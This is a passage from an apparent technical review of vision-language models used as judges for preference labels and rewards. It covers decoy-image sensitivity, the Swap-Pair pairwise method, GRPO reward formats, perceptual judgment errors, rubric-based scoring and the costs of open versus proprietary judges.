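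Adding an option often changes which one people prefer. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the decoy effect, which psychologists measure by asking people to choose between two comparable options and then adding a third that is worse than one of them in every respect. The third option makes people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it. Someone choosing by a fixed ranking of the options would not switch in this way.

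A strong added image can be a fair reason for a judge to reconsider its preference between A and B. If D shows all five cats that the prompt asks for, the judge might reasonably become stricter about A, which shows four. Chang and colleagues therefore added only images that the judge itself considered worse than both A and B.

### Fifty worse images and fifty near-copies

The images came from HPDv2, a public dataset in which people ranked nine generated images for each prompt. A, B and C were the three highest-ranked images. The possible additions were lower-ranked images for the same prompt and the lowest-ranked images for other prompts.

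Each judge rated the possible additions one at a time, and an image qualified for that judge only if it scored at least one point below both A and B. It also had to lose to both in pairwise comparisons, in both orders. The researchers ran the pairwise check on a random sample and on every image that changed the winner, and dropped any that failed. That left up to fifty worse images for each set of three. They added these one at a time, always in the same position, and counted a set as sensitive if the winner varied with the image added.

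Fifty attempts will sometimes change the winner by chance, especially if the judge finds A and B almost equal. To measure this, the researchers took one worse image per set and created up to fifty near-identical copies of it by shifting the picture by a pixel, changing the brightness by 1% and varying the compression. If the winner changes between these copies, the judge is responding to noise. Subtracting the rate of these changes leaves the excess, which is the rate of changes that depend on which worse image the judge sees.

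| Judge | Winner varies, worse images | Winner varies, near-copies | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The excess was between 22 and 31 percentage points for all five judges, each with a margin of error of about five or six points. Nearly all the changes were switches among A, B and C. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the worse image itself won in only 0.1% of messages. The same judge's excess was 20 points on 100 prompts that the researchers set aside until they had finalized their tests.

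They normally read the winner from the probabilities of the judge's first word. When they let Qwen3-VL-32B reply freely instead, adding the most disruptive worse image changed the winner in 31.8% of sets, and adding the most disruptive near-copy changed it in 11.0%, so the effect does not come from using first-word probabilities.

### How often one extra image matters

A developer normally judges a set once, so the rate over fifty attempts overstates the risk to any single label. With a randomly chosen worse image added, Qwen3-VL-8B picked a winner other than the most common one in 7.2% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a near-copy.

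Adding a fourth image to a set of three had a larger effect, changing the choice among the original three in 15–28% of sets, depending on the judge and the added image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the choice changed in 26.8% of sets with a worse image and 22.4% with a plain grey square, so most of the effect occurred even without meaningful content. Some of it may be position bias, because inserting an image before A changes A's number and place in the prompt. The fifty-image test avoids this problem by keeping A, B and C in the same places.

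Bad images don't change the judge's choice among A, B and C unusually often either. Fifty images screened to be bad changed it about as often as fifty unscreened images, each of which people had ranked highest for some other prompt. The screening matters because a judge might have a reason to reconsider after seeing a good image, but a switch after seeing a bad one is hard to defend.

Close decisions were affected most. The excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8 when the three original images were ones people had ranked first, fifth and ninth. Even with seven originals and one addition, the excess for Qwen3-VL-8B was 24.9 points.

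### Text answers and a proprietary judge

The effect also appeared with text. In a supplementary test on VL-RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B saw an image, a question and three written answers, including a worse answer that the researchers varied. The winner changed in 45.9% of 486 items when they used different worse answers and in 9.7% when they used near-copies of a single one, an excess of 36.2 points. The same judge's excess on generated images was 31.1 points, but the tests are too different for the gap to mean much. The text result is the study's most relevant to datasets like VLFeedback, but it covers only one judge, and in VLFeedback GPT-4V scored four answers instead of naming a winner.

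The evidence on proprietary judges is much weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 returned only text, so Chang and colleagues could not run the full search on it. Instead, they gave it the images that had most strongly affected Qwen3-VL-8B, three for each of 120 sets. At least one of the three changed the winner in 15.8% of sets, compared with 12.5% for random worse images and 20.0% for near-copies. Repeating the same question changed the winner in 18.3% of the sets where they tried it.

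These results give no evidence that the images found with Qwen work on Claude. They don't rule out an effect, because Claude's replies varied so much that a test with three attempts could easily miss a real one. Images found with Qwen3-VL-8B did work on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. Adding up to three of them changed the winner in 24.0% of sets, compared with 15.2% for the same number of randomly chosen worse images.

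*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found a similar effect when Jev, a hosted model that chooses among options, classified text. Adding one option that didn't closely duplicate an existing one changed the top choice on 5–6% of items overall and 14–16% of contested ones. Accuracy hardly changed, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

### Remedies that keep the listwise prompt

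Showing the same images in four orders and averaging the judge's probabilities reduced the excess from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the excess rose slightly, from 22.4 to 24.7 points, because averaging reduced the changes caused by near-copies but left those caused by different worse images almost unchanged. Correcting for the judge's preference for certain option numbers did not help much either, nor did blocking the model's attention between images.

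Screening worked better. Qwen3-VL-8B first rated every image alone, and the researchers removed those that scored well below the second best. The excess in the remaining listwise question then fell to 3.8 points. Screening failed on worse images that scored within a point of A or B, because they stayed in the list. The method needs only one extra rating per candidate and can work with a judge that returns only text.

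Averaging over candidate orders is still worthwhile because, in practice, order is a larger problem than adding a candidate. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B judge 128 groups of eight images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. Shuffling the eight images changed the winner in 62.5% of groups, while adding a worse image changed it in 29.0%. Averaging over eight orders cut the first figure to 25.0% and the second to 18.5%.

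When shuffling the candidates changed which image Qwen3-VL-8B picked from GenAI-Rank, a public set of images with human ratings, the ratings of the two images differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, the best image for a prompt scores only 0.62 points higher than a random one.

### Swap-Pair, step by step

Chang and colleagues propose a method called Swap-Pair, which compares images directly but never shows the judge more than two at a time:

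1. Show the judge images X and Y, with X first, and calculate the log-odds that it prefers X.
2. Ask again with Y first, and add the two log-odds for X. The sum is X's margin over Y. If it is positive, X beats Y.
3. Do the same for every pair.
4. Remove every covered candidate. A candidate is covered if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. Repeat until no covered candidates remain.
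5. Rank the rest by their wins against one another, with half a point for a tie. If several share first place, add up each one's margins against the others in the tie and pick the highest.

Adding the log-odds, like averaging them, cancels a constant preference for the first image. If the two verdicts contradict each other, a method that counts votes records a tie, but Swap-Pair keeps any slight preference that remains.

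The removal step matters when verdicts form a cycle. In this example, adapted from the study's supplement, each number is the margin of the row image over the column image.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +0.5 | −3 | +2 |
| B | −0.5 | – | +3 | +1 |
| C | +3 | −3 | – | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 | +1 | – |

Before D is added, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each has one win and no candidate covers another. The sum of each candidate's margins breaks the tie. A's sum is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, B's is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 and C's is 3 − 3 = 0, so B wins.

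D loses to A and B but beats C. If the method counted wins among all four, A and B would have two each, and A would take first place because it beats B. Adding D would have changed the winner from B to A, although nothing about A or B had changed. Swap-Pair removes D first, because B beats both D and C, the only image that D beats. The original three remain, and B wins again.

The result is stable, but B wins only because of the tie-break. The judge prefers A to B and has no consistent order for the three images, so B is not clearly the best.

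### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that adding a candidate D does not change the winner if D is covered in the enlarged set and the margins among the original candidates stay the same. This includes any D that loses every comparison. Reordering the candidates also does not change the winner, unless the last two tie-breaks both end in an exact tie, which never happened in 384 groups of eight images.

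The theorem assumes that the margin between two images depends only on those images and the judge. Asking about two images at a time guarantees this, as long as the computer processes each message separately. When the researchers processed messages in batches, rounding differences reversed the direction of about 0.3% of the pairwise margins.

Swap-Pair does not meet Sen's condition for every possible addition. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A wins. If D is added and beats A but loses to B and C, no candidate covers D. Swap-Pair removes C, which B covers, and leaves A, B and D in a cycle. The tie-break can then pick B, so adding D can change the winner from A to B. Chang and colleagues argue that an image that beats the winner is relevant information, which is reasonable, but the theorem still guarantees an unchanged winner only for some additions. It also does not imply that the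 judge's verdicts are right.

In the fifty-image test, Swap-Pair reduced the excess to between 0 and 1.4 points on the five judges. Most of this improvement comes from asking the judges to compare pairs of images. Simpler pairwise methods had an excess of at most 3.8 points on the two Qwen3-VL judges, because almost all the worse images lost every comparison.

### Picking the best of eight images

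Chang and colleagues compared ways of questioning the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, by having it pick the best of eight images for each of 256 prompts. They scored its picks with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict which images people prefer. The largest possible gain over a random choice is the difference in score between the best of the eight images and one chosen at random. They also used human ratings from GenAI-Rank, where the judge chose among nine images.

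One pairwise method in the comparison runs repeated knockout tournaments in random order. It is adapted from *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which uses such tournaments to reward long text answers. Another has the judge compare every pair in both orders and counts the votes, giving each candidate half a point when the two verdicts disagree.

| Method | Messages for 8 images | Share of possible gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of possible gain, human ratings |
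|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| Listwise, one message | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairwise, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 50.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairwise votes, both orders | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair did best on both measures. It led pairwise votes by 2.9 points in the human ratings, which could be due to chance, but by 8.1 points on HPSv2.1. Votes lose a lot of information with this judge. In another test, its two verdicts disagreed on 45% of pairs, which all counted as ties.

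Averaging the listwise question over eight orders gives the best trade-off between quality and number of messages. It did about as well as pairwise votes with eight messages instead of 56, and achieved 90% of Swap-Pair's gain on HPSv2.1. It was still sensitive to the other candidates, but it picked good images. Single scores and one listwise message were the weakest on HPSv2.1, but their order reverses under human ratings, so neither is clearly better.

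Removing covered candidates contributed little to these results. Ranking all eight images by wins, without removing any, achieved 62.7% of the possible gain. Removing covered candidates and choosing randomly among tied images achieved 62.4%, and breaking ties by margin instead raised this to 64.2%. A developer who wants a simpler method can therefore skip the removal step, count wins and break ties by margin. This loses the guarantee but lowers quality very little.

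Picking one winner also takes fewer than 56 messages. The judge can suggest a favourite in one listwise message, then compare it with each of the other seven images in both orders. If the favourite beats them all, every other image is covered, so the judging can stop. Otherwise, the process continues with an image that beat it. This method gave the same winners as full Swap-Pair with an average of 24.3 messages, but it does not help with training methods that need a reward for every image.

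### Do win counts prevent illusory advantages?

GRPO needs a reward for each image, and pointwise scoring takes the least compute to provide one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that these scores can mislead training when the images in a group are similar. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a small σ enlarges trivial gaps. They call the result an illusory advantage and show that the size of the training update grows in proportion to 1/σ.

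They connect this to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the images get worse. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with an earlier version of HPSv2.1, a scoring model, its images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps. Training with another scoring model, UnifiedReward, made the images drift towards an unnaturally dark style.

Pref-GRPO instead rewards each image with its share of pairwise wins. With eight images and a strict ranking, the shares run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, and their standard deviation is always 0.33. Wang and colleagues say this spread makes training less sensitive to trivial differences.

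The arithmetic supports only part of that argument. The nearly equal scores 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.9 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a tie counts as half a win, these scores become win shares of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give the same advantages. Win shares do limit the influence of one extreme score, and direct comparison may order similar images more accurately, but ranking the images does not make a trivial difference between them meaningful.

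An experiment in the same paper converted UnifiedReward's scores into win shares without changing the scoring model. This noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images. However, the overall score on the paper's own test of how well images follow prompts, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Using a pairwise judge raised it to 69.5. About 12% of the total improvement therefore came from replacing scores with win shares, and the rest from switching to a judge that compared images directly.

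Training with the pairwise reward also worked despite some errors, as the score fell only to 67.9 when the researchers reversed a random 10% of the verdicts. However, random errors are easier to tolerate than a consistent bias.

### Training a generator with each format

In a more controlled comparison, Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on groups of eight images and changed only how they obtained rewards from Qwen3-VL-8B. For Swap-Pair, each image's reward was its share of wins against the other seven, and they did not remove covered candidates. The theorem about picking a winner therefore cannot explain any improvement in training.

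The evaluation measured how often HPSv2.1 preferred the trained model's image to the original model's for the same prompt. The 200-step results average 16 training runs per reward, and the 600-step results average eight.

| Reward | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 56.2% | – | – |
| Listwise, one message | 55.0% | 58.6% | 43.6 |
| Listwise, averaged over eight orders | 62.1% | 67.2% | 55.1 |
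| Pairwise, one order | 62.6% | 68.1% | 61.5 |
| Three tournaments | 60.4% | – | 56.6 |
| Pairwise votes, both orders | 63.2% | 69.9% | 81.2 |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4% | 74.3% | 81.2 |

Swap-Pair led single scores by about ten points and the plain listwise question by about eleven, far too much to put down to chance. With eight more runs of each, its lead over pairwise votes was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance because the margin of error included zero. Asking in the second order as well and counting votes added only 0.6 points to the win rate of one-order pairs, while summing the log-odds instead of counting votes added another 3.2. Most of Swap-Pair's lead over one-order pairs therefore seems to come from the log-odds, although either gain on its own could be due to chance.

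Position bias may also have weakened the one-order reward. When the judge compared each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of comparisons. The first image in a group received an average reward of 0.625 and the last 0.376, although position in the group was unrelated to quality. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 at every position.

The extra judging time was worthwhile in this experiment. A model trained for 200 steps with Swap-Pair took 4.5 GPU-hours and scored 8.5 points higher than one trained for 600 steps with the plain listwise reward, which took 7.3 GPU-hours. Chang and colleagues estimate that averaging over eight orders would have come closer, trailing Swap-Pair by 3.5 points given the same 4.5 GPU-hours.

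Five people also compared images from the trained models on 300 new prompts, giving 1,500 judgments for each comparison. They preferred the Swap-Pair model's image to the original model's 62.0% of the time, counting a tie as half. They also preferred it to images from models trained with other rewards: 58.6% of the time against the plain listwise question, 55.9% against the order-averaged one, 54.6% against one-order pairs and 53.1% against pairwise votes, though the last result could be due to chance. They did not compare it with the model trained on single scores, so the evidence for Swap-Pair's lead over pointwise judging in training comes only from automatic measures.

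Automated scores such as HPSv2.1 can differ from human preferences. A model trained directly on HPSv2.1's scores won 83.6% of comparisons judged by HPSv2.1, far more than the Swap-Pair model, but people preferred the Swap-Pair model's images 58.1% of the time.

Results also varied a lot between runs. Swap-Pair led the plain listwise reward by only 1.1 points in the first three runs, but by 11.4 over all sixteen. An early analysis with a few runs of each was inconclusive, so the researchers added more and set a stricter threshold for significance. A developer comparing two judging formats with one run each could easily pick the worse one.

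The main experiment used small batches and a penalty ten times stronger than a public training recipe's for moving away from the original model. Chang and colleagues then compared the rewards again with the recipe's penalty and batch size, using three runs per reward. Swap-Pair won 79.1% of comparisons with the original model, against 73.9% for Pref-GRPO and 72.4% for the order-averaged listwise reward. The lead over Pref-GRPO could be due to chance, and the two methods used different judges. When both used Pref-GRPO's judge in the smaller experiment, the gap was 2.2 points, again within the margin of error.

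Swap-Pair also did well on FLUX.1-dev, with a win rate of 62.7% compared with 53.4% for the plain listwise reward. But most of the training evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter judge, and all of it concerns image generators. A model that writes answers about images might respond differently, especially if it is trained with DPO on selected pairs rather than GRPO on whole groups.

### When pointwise rewards still make sense

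Some developers of image generators still use pointwise rewards. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes training two reward models with the same architecture, one on pairwise preferences and the other on absolute scores, and using each to train a generator. The team chose absolute scores because these record how good an image is as well as which image is better. This choice is consistent with the results for Swap-Pair, since both reward models scored one image at a time once trained. But it suggests that a reward model can learn something from good absolute scores that pairwise labels leave out.

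The reward model in *Think Before You Score* (2026) learns from pairwise preferences but scores each image separately while the generator trains, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the size of the group. In contrast, doubling the group from eight images to sixteen raises the number of Swap-Pair messages from 56 to 240.

Swap-Pair also needs the judge's token probabilities, which many proprietary models do not provide. If the judge returns only text, a developer can still ask it about each pair in both orders and count the votes. This takes as many judge calls and, with Qwen3-VL-8B, achieved 56.1% of the possible gain, compared with 64.2% for Swap-Pair.

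## Does the judge check answers against the image?

A judge can reward an answer that describes something that isn't in the picture, even if its judgments don't depend on the order of the answers or on which other candidates it sees. It may misread the picture, or it may read the picture correctly when asked about it directly but accept a false description from a fluent answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* calls both failures perceptual judgment bias.

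### What each format lets the judge notice

One of the paper's examples of pointwise judging uses a table of Nobel Prize winners. The 1990s column lists 8 for Canada and 1 for Italy, and a model was asked how many more Canada had. It answered that Canada had 7 and Italy 3, a difference of 4. People gave this answer 1 out of 5, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it a 4 and called it accurate. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, an open judge model, copied the right figures from the table and calculated the correct difference of 7, but still gave the answer a 5.

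In pairwise judging, a second answer with a difference of 7 would have shown the judge which figures to check. But a second answer can also mislead. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a photograph of a park bench and two answers to the question of what the park is called. One answer correctly said that the name wasn't visible. The other invented a name and claimed that it was inscribed on the bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model answered that the name could not be determined when the researchers asked it directly. If both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them doesn't reveal it, so the judge can only choose on other grounds.

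A listwise judge compares more answers at once, so it is more likely to see a disagreement but also more likely to see a false claim repeated. In VLFeedback's tent example, three of the four answers shared a mistake and GPT-4V still ranked the correct one first, but a weaker judge might have sided with the majority. No study here gives one judge the same contradictory answers in all three formats, so it is unclear in which format a judge catches the most visual errors.

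### When the fuller answer is wrong

Zou and colleagues measured how often judges choose the more informative answer over the one people prefer. They took pairs of answers from Chen and colleagues' benchmark and had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning it offered more explanation, facts or context. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer.

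As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs where they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59 points. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41 points. GPT-4o still agreed with people on 66.5% of all pairs, because they preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of them. If the two kinds of pairs had been equally common, its overall agreement would have been about 56%. Length explains part of the gap, which shrank to 45 points for GPT-4o when the two answers were similar in length.

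People may sometimes have preferred the less informative answer because it was short, so some of the 26.3% may not be failures to check the picture. Still, a judge with this habit would produce preference pairs that teach a model to add plausible details whether or not they are true.

### Changing only the visual details

To isolate visual errors, *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias* alters the answers but not the images. The researchers started with correct answers from MMPR, a public preference dataset. A strong model such as GPT-5 listed a few visual details behind each answer, like a colour or a count, and then wrote two false versions of the answer. The first changed some of those details but kept the reasoning. The second also contained a reasoning error. For the Nobel table, the first might be "7 and 3, so 4 more" and the second "7 and 3, so 10 more".

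Untrained judges distinguished the correct answer from one with both visual and reasoning errors more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell by over ten percentage points when the wrong answer had only visual errors, so some of their apparent success at checking the image came from spotting bad reasoning.

The researchers then asked the judges the original questions directly, to see whether they could read the pictures they had misjudged. The table covers pairs where only the visual details were wrong.

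| Judge | Judged correctly | Misjudged, wrong when asked directly | Misjudged, right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of the errors came from judges that could answer the question themselves. The split is approximate because a direct question tests reasoning as well as perception, and an answer can affect what the judge reports seeing. In another example, Qwen3-VL-4B tried to count the green particles in two flasks and got 9 and 7, the same numbers as in the answer it was judging. It gave that answer a 5, while people gave it a 1.

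The training in the last row used about 3,000 sets of three answers, each made up of a correct answer and two false versions of it. The judge had to rank the correct answer first, the one with only visual errors second and the one with both kinds of error last. In GRPO, the judge received a third of a point for each of the three pairs it put in the right order, and nothing if its reply broke the required format.

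Training also improved the judges' agreement with people on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, though by less. The table shows two judges before and after training. The GPT-4V figures for scores and pairs come from *LLaVA-Critic* and are lower than those Chen and colleagues reported.

| Format and measure | Flex-Judge 7B | Qwen3-VL 4B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: correlation | 0.303 → 0.350 | 0.356 → 0.381 | 0.424 |
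| Pairs with ties: accuracy | 0.514 → 0.520 | 0.543 → 0.554 | 0.538 |
| Pairs without ties: accuracy | 0.623 → 0.645 | 0.663 → 0.691 | 0.717 |
| Rankings: edit distance (lower is better) | 0.517 → 0.505 | 0.498 → 0.444 | 0.361 |

The correlations in the first row are plain averages over the benchmark's 14 datasets. The paper reports higher averages for the trained open judges, 0.466 and 0.457, which don't match its per-dataset results. With plain averages, neither judge matches GPT-4V at scoring, although the paper says they are comparable to leading proprietary judges. It also says its method beats most proprietary judges at ranking, but both GPT-4V and Gemini, at 0.432, did better.

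Even so, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL ranked answers better after training than the untrained 8-billion-parameter version, which had an edit distance of 0.469.

Little of the improvement on the benchmark came from the altered answers. In a separate comparison, training Flex-Judge on ordinary MMPR pairs raised its printed score correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on the altered answers raised it only to 0.458, and rewarding whole rankings instead of pairs raised it to 0.476. The altered answers may have helped more with purely visual errors, where accuracy rose from 76.6% to 85.7%. But that test used answers altered in the same way as the training data, so models' natural mistakes could be harder to catch.

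### Do judges fail at perception or reasoning?

In an influential earlier analysis, *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) attributed judges' errors to perception. They collected 1,250 pairs of answers and labelled the type of visual mistake in 895 of them. Judges were wrong on more than 67% of pairs that depended on whether an object was present or on recognising something such as text or a scene, compared with an average of 41.8% of reasoning pairs.

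The way the researchers chose the pairs explains at least part of this difference. They kept pairs on general questions and hallucination only if four small judges all got them wrong, but did not filter the reasoning pairs this way. One of the four judges was Qwen2-VL-7B, so its 80.9% error rate on recognition is partly a result of the selection. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models were right more than 95% of the time.

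Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the study, also doesn't fit the conclusion, since it was right on 72.5% of hallucination pairs but only 64.2% of reasoning pairs. The benchmark shows that weak judges of 2024 made many visual mistakes, but not that judges in general are worse at perception than at reasoning.

Newer models have since scored higher than GPT-4o's 65.8% on the same benchmark. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report 78.3% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.5%, but they flag that result as possibly contaminated, meaning the model may have seen the test data in training. They don't break the results down by type of mistake.

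The answer may differ between models on the same benchmark. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) gives a model better visual information while keeping its original reasoning, then gives it better reasoning while keeping its original perception of the image. Which change corrects more errors depends on both the model and the benchmark. The study covers models that answer questions, but the same test would work for judges.

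*VL-RewardBench* also compared two versions of LLaVA-Critic. The pointwise version, which scored answers separately, was right on 52.9% of pairs, and the pairwise version, which compared them, on 47.4%. The pointwise version did 9.1 points better on hallucination, while the pairwise version did better on reasoning. The benchmark selected its hallucination pairs using small judges that compared answers in pairs, one of which was closely related to LLaVA-Critic. This favoured pairs that this kind of judge gets wrong in pairwise comparison, so the hallucination result may not mean that pointwise judging helps a judge look at the picture.

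### Pictures that should make no difference

A picture can also affect a judge when it has no bearing on the answer. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 models label how figurative a phrase was in each of 200 sentences. For example, "kicked the bucket" can mean that someone died or that someone's foot hit a bucket. Each sentence came with a picture of the meaning it used, a picture of the other meaning, or no picture. The researchers instructed the models to ignore any picture.

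Adding a matching picture changed 20.5% of labels and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%, compared with 11.6% for deleting the instruction to ignore the picture. When the two pictures led to different labels, the misleading one had shifted the label towards its own meaning only 37% of the time, so the models were not simply following what they saw.

Agreement with people stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all three conditions, because the picture corrected about as many labels as it made wrong. The study used labels for single sentences, so it doesn't show how often an irrelevant picture would reverse a preference between two answers. It also lacked a blank-picture comparison, which *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) includes in its tests of judges.

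A judge that ignored the images would pass Omar and colleagues' test perfectly, so we also need to check that verdicts change when a relevant detail changes. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) does this with simulated sequences of events.

### A checklist for each picture

Yu and colleagues give the judge a checklist, or rubric, written for each picture and question. Several frontier models draft one independently, and a further prompt merges the drafts, keeping the items that appear in most of them. If a dataset has trustworthy human answers, the models receive them as input when drafting. Each item is either essential or additional, and states what to check, the correct fact and a weight from 1 to 3.

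The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, then assesses each answer against the rubric. It gives each item a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1, repeats this three times, and the median becomes the item's credit s. With w for the weight, the answer's total is

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

In one example, a table shows 11 marbles, 4 of them green and the rest red, and the question asks for the probability of picking one that isn't red. Answer A says 8/11 and answer B says 4/11. The rubric gives 3 points for the correct probability, 1 for the total of 11 and 1 for the count of 4. A gets one point, for the total, and B gets all five. The judge no longer has to count the marbles, because the rubric contains the correct numbers.

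The judge can still make mistakes. In an example about whether a door was open, it gave an answer half credit on a rubric item about a door the answer never mentioned.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Chen and colleagues' benchmark | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65.5% | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 60.2% | 72.5% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
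| With rubrics | 73.5% | 82.1% | 69.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no rubrics | 78.3% | 81.9% | 70.4% | 74.9% |

Rubrics raised the small judge to GPT-5.4's level on average, but slightly lowered its accuracy on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The comparison makes the small judge look better than it is, because stronger models had already examined the images and written down the facts.

To make preference pairs, Yu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from the model they were training. The chosen answer had to get full credit on every essential item, except that one item could get half credit. The rejected answer had to fail an essential item or get half credit on two. These rules exclude pairs like the one in VLFeedback where a false sentence was preferred to a false "Yes." The two answers' total scores also had to differ by a minimum amount, five points in the larger of two experiments.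 The marble answers are only four points apart, so that pair would not have qualified there, even though one answer was clearly better.

In the smaller experiment, DPO on these pairs raised Qwen3-VL-30B's average on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and science questions from 81.1 to 82.7. DPO on pairs based only on whether the final answer was correct lowered it to 75.8. This is good evidence that the content of an answer matters as well as its conclusion, but the experiment didn't include pairs based on ordinary judge scores, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics added.

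The larger experiment aimed for concise answers. The trained model scored 61.0 on the team's own benchmark, while the original model scored 52.4 when prompted to be brief and 59.5 without that instruction. Yu and colleagues emphasise the 8.7-point gain over the brief-prompt score, but the gain over the original model's normal performance was only 1.5 points.

### What a change of format can fix

A different prompt or format can help when the judge is able to read the picture but doesn't use what it sees. Correcting every such error would have raised Flex-Judge's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.7% on the test with altered visual details. Fixing the remaining errors would require better perception, or facts from a person or a stronger model.

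Zou and colleagues tried to make judges use the image. Their judge first corrects each answer against the image, for example by changing an unsupported "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner". It then merges the corrections into one text and compares the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Chen and colleagues' benchmark from 66.5% to 75.8%. Where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The extra step roughly doubled judging time in a test with another model.

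GPT-4o's overall accuracy as a judge fell to 65.1% when it had to write its own answer before seeing the candidates. It then tended to reject true details that its answer had left out.

The correction step helped weaker models less. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained only 3.3 points, because a judge that misreads the picture will also miscorrect the answers. Training on altered details has similar limits. One answer described a man in a photograph as holding a plate at a 90-degree angle. People gave it 1 out of 5, but Flex-Judge judged it accurate both before and after training. Showing Flex-Judge a second answer with the right angle would help only if it could tell which answer matched the photograph.

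## Can an open judge replace a proprietary one?

A judge that misreads the picture gives bad labels in any format, and proprietary models have usually read pictures better than open ones, whose weights anyone can download. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested both kinds on 4,000 pairs covering image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 3 Pro picked the output that people preferred 76.3% of the time, and GPT-5 72.2%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 64.6%, which was better than the 59.7% scored by GPT-4o, a proprietary model commonly used as a judge.

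### What a proprietary judge costs

GPT-4o labels are cheap. *LLaVA-Critic* puts their price at about 690 dollars for three rounds of DPO. If each round used 9,400 prompts with five answers each and compared every pair in both orders, the total is 564,000 comparisons at about an eighth of a cent each.

Running an open judge also costs money. For *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a machine with eight A100 GPUs for 48 hours to collect data for about 16,000 prompts. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, that comes to about 770 dollars, more than twice what GPT-4V's ratings cost for the whole of VLFeedback. The 48 hours presumably include generating the answers as well as judging them, but the comparison still gives little reason to switch to an open judge just to save money.

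Changing model versions are a bigger problem, because nobody can repeat the labelling once a company updates or withdraws the model. *LLaVA-Critic* had to grade one benchmark with a different version of GPT-4 after OpenAI retired the original interface. It also reran GPT-4V on Chen and colleagues' benchmark and got 53.8% on pairs with ties, compared with 63.6% in the original study. A model update could explain the gap, but so could differences in the test items, since the two papers give different item counts.

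Many proprietary models also return only text, which rules out averaging over score probabilities or adding log-odds across two presentation orders. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) notes that caption scores calculated from token probabilities tend to match human judgments more closely than scores calculated without them. A developer who trains on a proprietary judge's labels also trains on its preferences, which may include a bias toward its own answers.

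### Do judges favour their own family?

GPT-4V gave its own answers the highest average rating in VLFeedback. It may have favoured them because they were its own, or they may have been the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) instead check whether other judges rate those answers as highly.

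Models from four open families wrote text answers to 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, except pairs that included its own. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting half a win when the two orders gave different results.

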